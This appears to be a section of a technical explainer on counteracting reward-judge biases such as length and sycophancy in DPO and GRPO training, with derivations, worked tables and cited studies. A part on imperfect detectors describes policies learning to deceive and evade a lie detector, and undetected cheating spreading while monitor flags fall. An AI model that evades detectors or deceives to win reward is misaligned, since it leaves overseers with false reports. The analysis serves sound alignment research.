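Developers can also leave the judge's scores alone and change how training uses them. They can penalize a trait to offset the extra score the judge gives it, or they can limit how far training moves the policy. A penalty requires a way to detect the trait. A program can measure length exactly, but most traits need a detector that makes mistakes, and over several rounds the policy can learn to exploit those mistakes.

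### A length penalty inside DPO

In reinforcement learning, developers can simply subtract a penalty from each answer's reward. DPO has no separate reward model, so the penalty has to go into the loss. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how to do this. They start from the usual objective and charge α for each token:

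average reward − α × average length − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

This is the standard objective with r(y) − α|y| in place of r(y), where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The exact solution is therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(η(r(y) − α|y|)) / Z

Solving for the judge's reward gives

r(y) = (1/η) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + α|y| + a term that depends only on the prompt

As in ordinary DPO, the last term cancels within a pair. Training then adjusts π until

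σ( (1/η) × [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))] + α(|w| − |l|) )

is high for the recorded winners w and losers l.

Because the length term has a plus sign, a longer winner raises this value. The term accounts for part of the win, which leaves less for the policy to learn. Suppose α = 0.01. The value starts at 62% instead of 50% if the winner is 50 tokens longer, and at 38% if it is 50 tokens shorter. DPO's push is proportional to the value's distance from 100%, so the pair with the shorter winner initially has about 1.6 times as much influence. The same derivation works for any trait that developers can detect, with a penalty for the trait in place of α|y|.

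Park and colleagues tested the loss on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. In a dataset of conversations with an assistant, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. Most of that growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate peaked at the same point. With the penalty, the win rate improved steadily over two passes and ended higher than the ordinary model's, with answers almost half as long. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers, so length can't explain the higher win rate. With another model, Phi-2, the penalty cut average answer length only from 276 tokens to 269.

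The penalty can also be too weak to hold length down over several rounds. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, added it to four rounds of iterative DPO. Answers grew from 1,409 characters to 1,709 with the ordinary loss and to 1,613 with the penalised one, so the penalty prevented only about a third of the growth. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's scores prevented even less of it. Kim and colleagues chose the penalty strength that performed best, which may not be the one that controls length best. A length penalty worked better in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' three rounds.

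Kim and colleagues got better results by holding constant the mix of features that the policy learns to produce. They used GPT-4o to infer which features, such as conciseness or vividness, had decided 10,000 recorded preferences. Classifiers then assigned features to new prompts in the same overall proportions, and the researchers instructed the model to write answers with those features. After four rounds, answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 2,412 for the same training method without this control, and the length-controlled win rate was slightly higher. Because the method is designed to preserve the original preferences, it would also preserve any bias in them.

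Changing the training data may not be enough either. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, rebalancing the DPO data towards shorter preferred answers cut answer length only from 2,064 tokens to 2,010. The developers got answers below 1,300 tokens by switching to GRPO with a strong penalty based on each answer's length relative to a larger model's answer to the same prompt.

That penalty multiplies the reward by a fraction, so it would raise a negative reward instead of lowering it. A 50% penalty would change a score of −2 to −1, and a bad answer would gain by being long. The developers reversed the adjustment for negative rewards, which lowers the −2 to −3. The policy learned to exploit the reward under every simpler or milder penalty they tried.

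Another option is to average over tokens. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a version of DPO that is meant to remove length bias by dividing each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. This can remove only bias that comes from the loss, because a judge that prefers long answers will still pick them as winners. SimPO also averages over tokens, and it didn't keep answers short.

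### The smallest penalty that stops a trait from growing

Shapira and colleagues derive how large a penalty needs to be. They prove that exactly one policy stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the result of ordinary training without raising the trait's share. They also prove that developers can reach this policy by subtracting a constant λ from the reward of every answer with the trait.

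The value of λ follows from the formula for one round. As before, p is the trait's share in the reference model, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(ηr) among answers with and without the trait. The penalty multiplies m₁ by e^(−ηλ), so the new share is

p × e^(−ηλ) × m₁ / (p × e^(−ηλ) × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

This equals p when e^(−ηλ) × m₁ = m₀, which gives

λ = (1/η) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, the trait would not have grown anyway, and λ is zero.

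In the running example, m₁/m₀ = e^(ηb), so λ = b = 0.5. The penalty cancels the bonus, and the share of answers with summaries stays at 20% in every round, even with a moving reference. The policy still learns about quality because the penalty doesn't change comparisons between answers that both have summaries or both lack them.

The formula stops the share from growing, but it also cancels the effect of any real difference in quality between answers with and without summaries. If answers with summaries really are better by 0.5 units, the formula gives λ = 1, and if they are worse by 0.5, it gives λ = 0. The share stays at 20% in both cases, although an unbiased judge would have raised it in the first and lowered it in the second. Developers who want to remove only the judge's bias should set λ to the value of b from matched pairs.

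Small errors in the estimate of b add up when the reference is updated each round. If λ is too low by 0.065, the standard error from 1,000 matched pairs, the share reaches 25.7% after five rounds. It rises further, to 40.5%, if the judge's bonus grows from 0.5 to 0.9 over the five rounds while λ stays at 0.5. This is another reason to repeat the matched-pair test before each round.

In principle, λ should differ from prompt to prompt, but Shapira and colleagues note that this would take too much computation and might not generalise to new prompts. They suggest using a single λ for all prompts that keeps the average share constant. A constant average can hide opposite changes on different prompts. If the judge's bonus is 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, a λ of about 0.58 keeps the average at 20%, but summaries rise to 28% on the first half and fall to 12% on the second.

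Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in training. The closest evidence comes from *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman trained a small classifier to score sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems after telling it that the user liked or disliked each one, and selected the highest-reward answer from up to 32 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the selected feedback followed the user's opinion more under the original reward and less under the corrected one. They set the penalty so that it typically varied three quarters as much as the reward did, and left its effect on general performance to later work.

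### When the detector makes mistakes

The calculation of λ assumes that developers can always recognise the trait. Suppose instead that a detector flags 80% of the answers that have summaries and 10% of those that don't. It might recognise a paragraph that begins "In summary" but miss one that repeats the answer without such an opening. Assume that it always classifies the same answer the same way.

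There are four groups of answers, with λ = 0.5, η = 1 and a moving reference. Each round multiplies a group's weight by e raised to the group's net reward. A group's share is its weight divided by the total weight.

| Group | Starting weight | Net reward per round | Weight after 5 rounds | Share after 5 | Share after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, flagged | 0.16 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.160 | 11.6% | 2.3% |
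| Summary, missed | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.487 | 35.5% | 87.1% |
| No summary, flagged | 0.08 | −0.5 | 0.007 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| No summary, not flagged | 0.72 | 0 | 0.720 | 52.4% | 10.6% |

Only the summaries that the detector misses gain weight, and they start as 4% of answers. The next table compares the true share of summaries with the share of answers that the detector flags.

| Round | Summaries, no penalty | Summaries, with penalty | Answers flagged |
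|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| 1 | 29% | 23% | 21% |
| 5 | 75% | 47% | 12% |
| 10 | 97% | 89% | 2% |

The penalty slows the growth of summaries, but a developer who watches the detector's flags will think summaries are disappearing. The detector hasn't changed, but the share of summaries it finds falls from 80% at the start to 25% after five rounds and 3% after ten, because the policy comes to write mostly the kind it misses.

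A larger penalty doesn't solve this. With λ = 1, summaries still reach 41% after five rounds, and the detector flags only 1% of answers. A detector that finds 99% of summaries delays the problem, holding their share to 23% after five rounds, but the share reaches 41% after ten.

Random mistakes are much less harmful. If the detector had the same error rates but erred independently each time, an answer with a summary would lose 0.4 on average and one without would lose 0.05. The summary would still earn a bonus of 0.15, which raising λ to 0.71 would remove. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested how well training tolerates random errors by deliberately corrupting pass-or-fail rewards based on unit tests. The best average test score was 0.892 when 5% of passes and 5% of failures were reversed, and still 0.869 at 30%. It fell to 0.781 at 50%, where the verdicts carry no information.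 Most settings had only one run, so small differences between them mean little.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested an imperfect detector. Their simulated labellers preferred a false answer to a true one unless a lie detector flagged it. With GRPO, some policies gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. Others became honest when the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

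Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between DPO and GRPO partly to exploration. Their DPO runs used a fixed set of answers, while GRPO kept sampling new ones and could find some that the detector missed. Iterative DPO also collects new answers each round, so it may lose some of the protection that a fixed set provides. The models had also already been trained to be honest, which matters because a KL penalty helps only if the reference model behaves well.

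Detectors of other kinds of misbehaviour have the same weakness. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a penalty on detected cheating can make undetected cheating spread while the number of flags falls. Because of this risk, according to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an answer.

The detector that supplies the penalty therefore shouldn't also be the monitor. Developers should keep the monitor out of training, as they would a gold judge, and shouldn't use it to choose between versions of the model. For something as visible as a summary, reading a sample of answers may be enough monitoring. After five rounds in the example, a person who reads 100 random answers will find about 47 with summaries, while the detector flags about 12.

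### When good answers have the trait

A penalty also discourages the trait in answers where it is useful. A closing summary may help at the end of a long explanation, and a difficult question may need a long answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on Zephyr, doubling the length penalty cut the win rate by more than half.

False alarms cause a related loss. In the example, answers that the detector wrongly flags as having a summary fall from 8% of the total to 0.5% in five rounds. If these answers end with a paragraph that gives a useful conclusion, the policy will almost stop writing such conclusions.

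Developers can reduce this harm by applying the penalty only where the trait is bad. Shapira and colleagues penalise agreement only on prompts that express a false belief, so the policy can still agree with users who are right, but this requires knowing which beliefs are false. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several length penalties. One is weaker on problems the policy often gets wrong, and another depends on how an answer's length compares with the lengths of correct answers to the same problem. Both require a way to check correctness, which is available for mathematics but not for most open-ended prompts.

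### Limiting every change

Developers who can't detect a trait reliably can reduce the optimisation strength, stop after fewer rounds or keep the original model as the reference. None of these requires knowing the judge's biases, but each also limits improvements in quality.

To see the trade-off, suppose half of the original answers are good, the judge gives good answers one extra unit of reward, and neither summaries nor the detector's mistakes are related to quality. The table shows the result after five ideal rounds, except where training stops early. The reference moves and η = 1 unless otherwise noted in the row.

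| Training | Good answers | Answers with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| η reduced to 0.2 | 73.1% | 29.2% |
| Stopped after two rounds | 88.1% | 40.5% |
| Fixed reference | 73.1% | 29.2% |
| Penalty, perfect detector | 99.3% | 20.0% |
| Penalty, imperfect detector | 99.3% | 47.1% |
| Penalty, imperfect detector, fixed reference | 73.1% | 22.7% |

In this example, the three blunt methods are equivalent because they only reduce the total push on the policy. With any of them, a developer who wants 88% good answers has to accept summaries in 40.5% of answers. Restarting from the original model and resetting the reference has the same effect as keeping the reference fixed.

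Early stopping is still attractive because each round adds fewer good answers relative to the unnecessary summaries it adds. The first round raises the share of good answers by 23 percentage points and the share of answers with unnecessary summaries by 9. The fifth raises good answers by only 1 point and summaries by 10. True quality never falls here, so developers can't rely on a gold judge to find the best stopping point and have to decide how many more unnecessary summaries to accept for a given improvement.

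Park and colleagues compared strongly optimised models that had a length penalty with models trained at a tenth of the strength without one. The two groups wrote answers of similar length, but the penalised models had higher win rates, by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries of Reddit posts. For a trait as easy to measure as length, a targeted penalty was therefore clearly better than weaker training.

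However, weaker optimisation doesn't always reduce quality, because it can prevent overoptimisation. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, the length penalty alone gave answers of 1,274 tokens and a score of 82.7 on a public test. Also making the KL penalty ten times stronger shortened answers to 1,220 tokens and raised the score to 86.0, slightly above DPO's 85.1. On the company's own test, the stronger KL penalty lowered the score from 59.1 to 58.3, still above DPO's 57.4.
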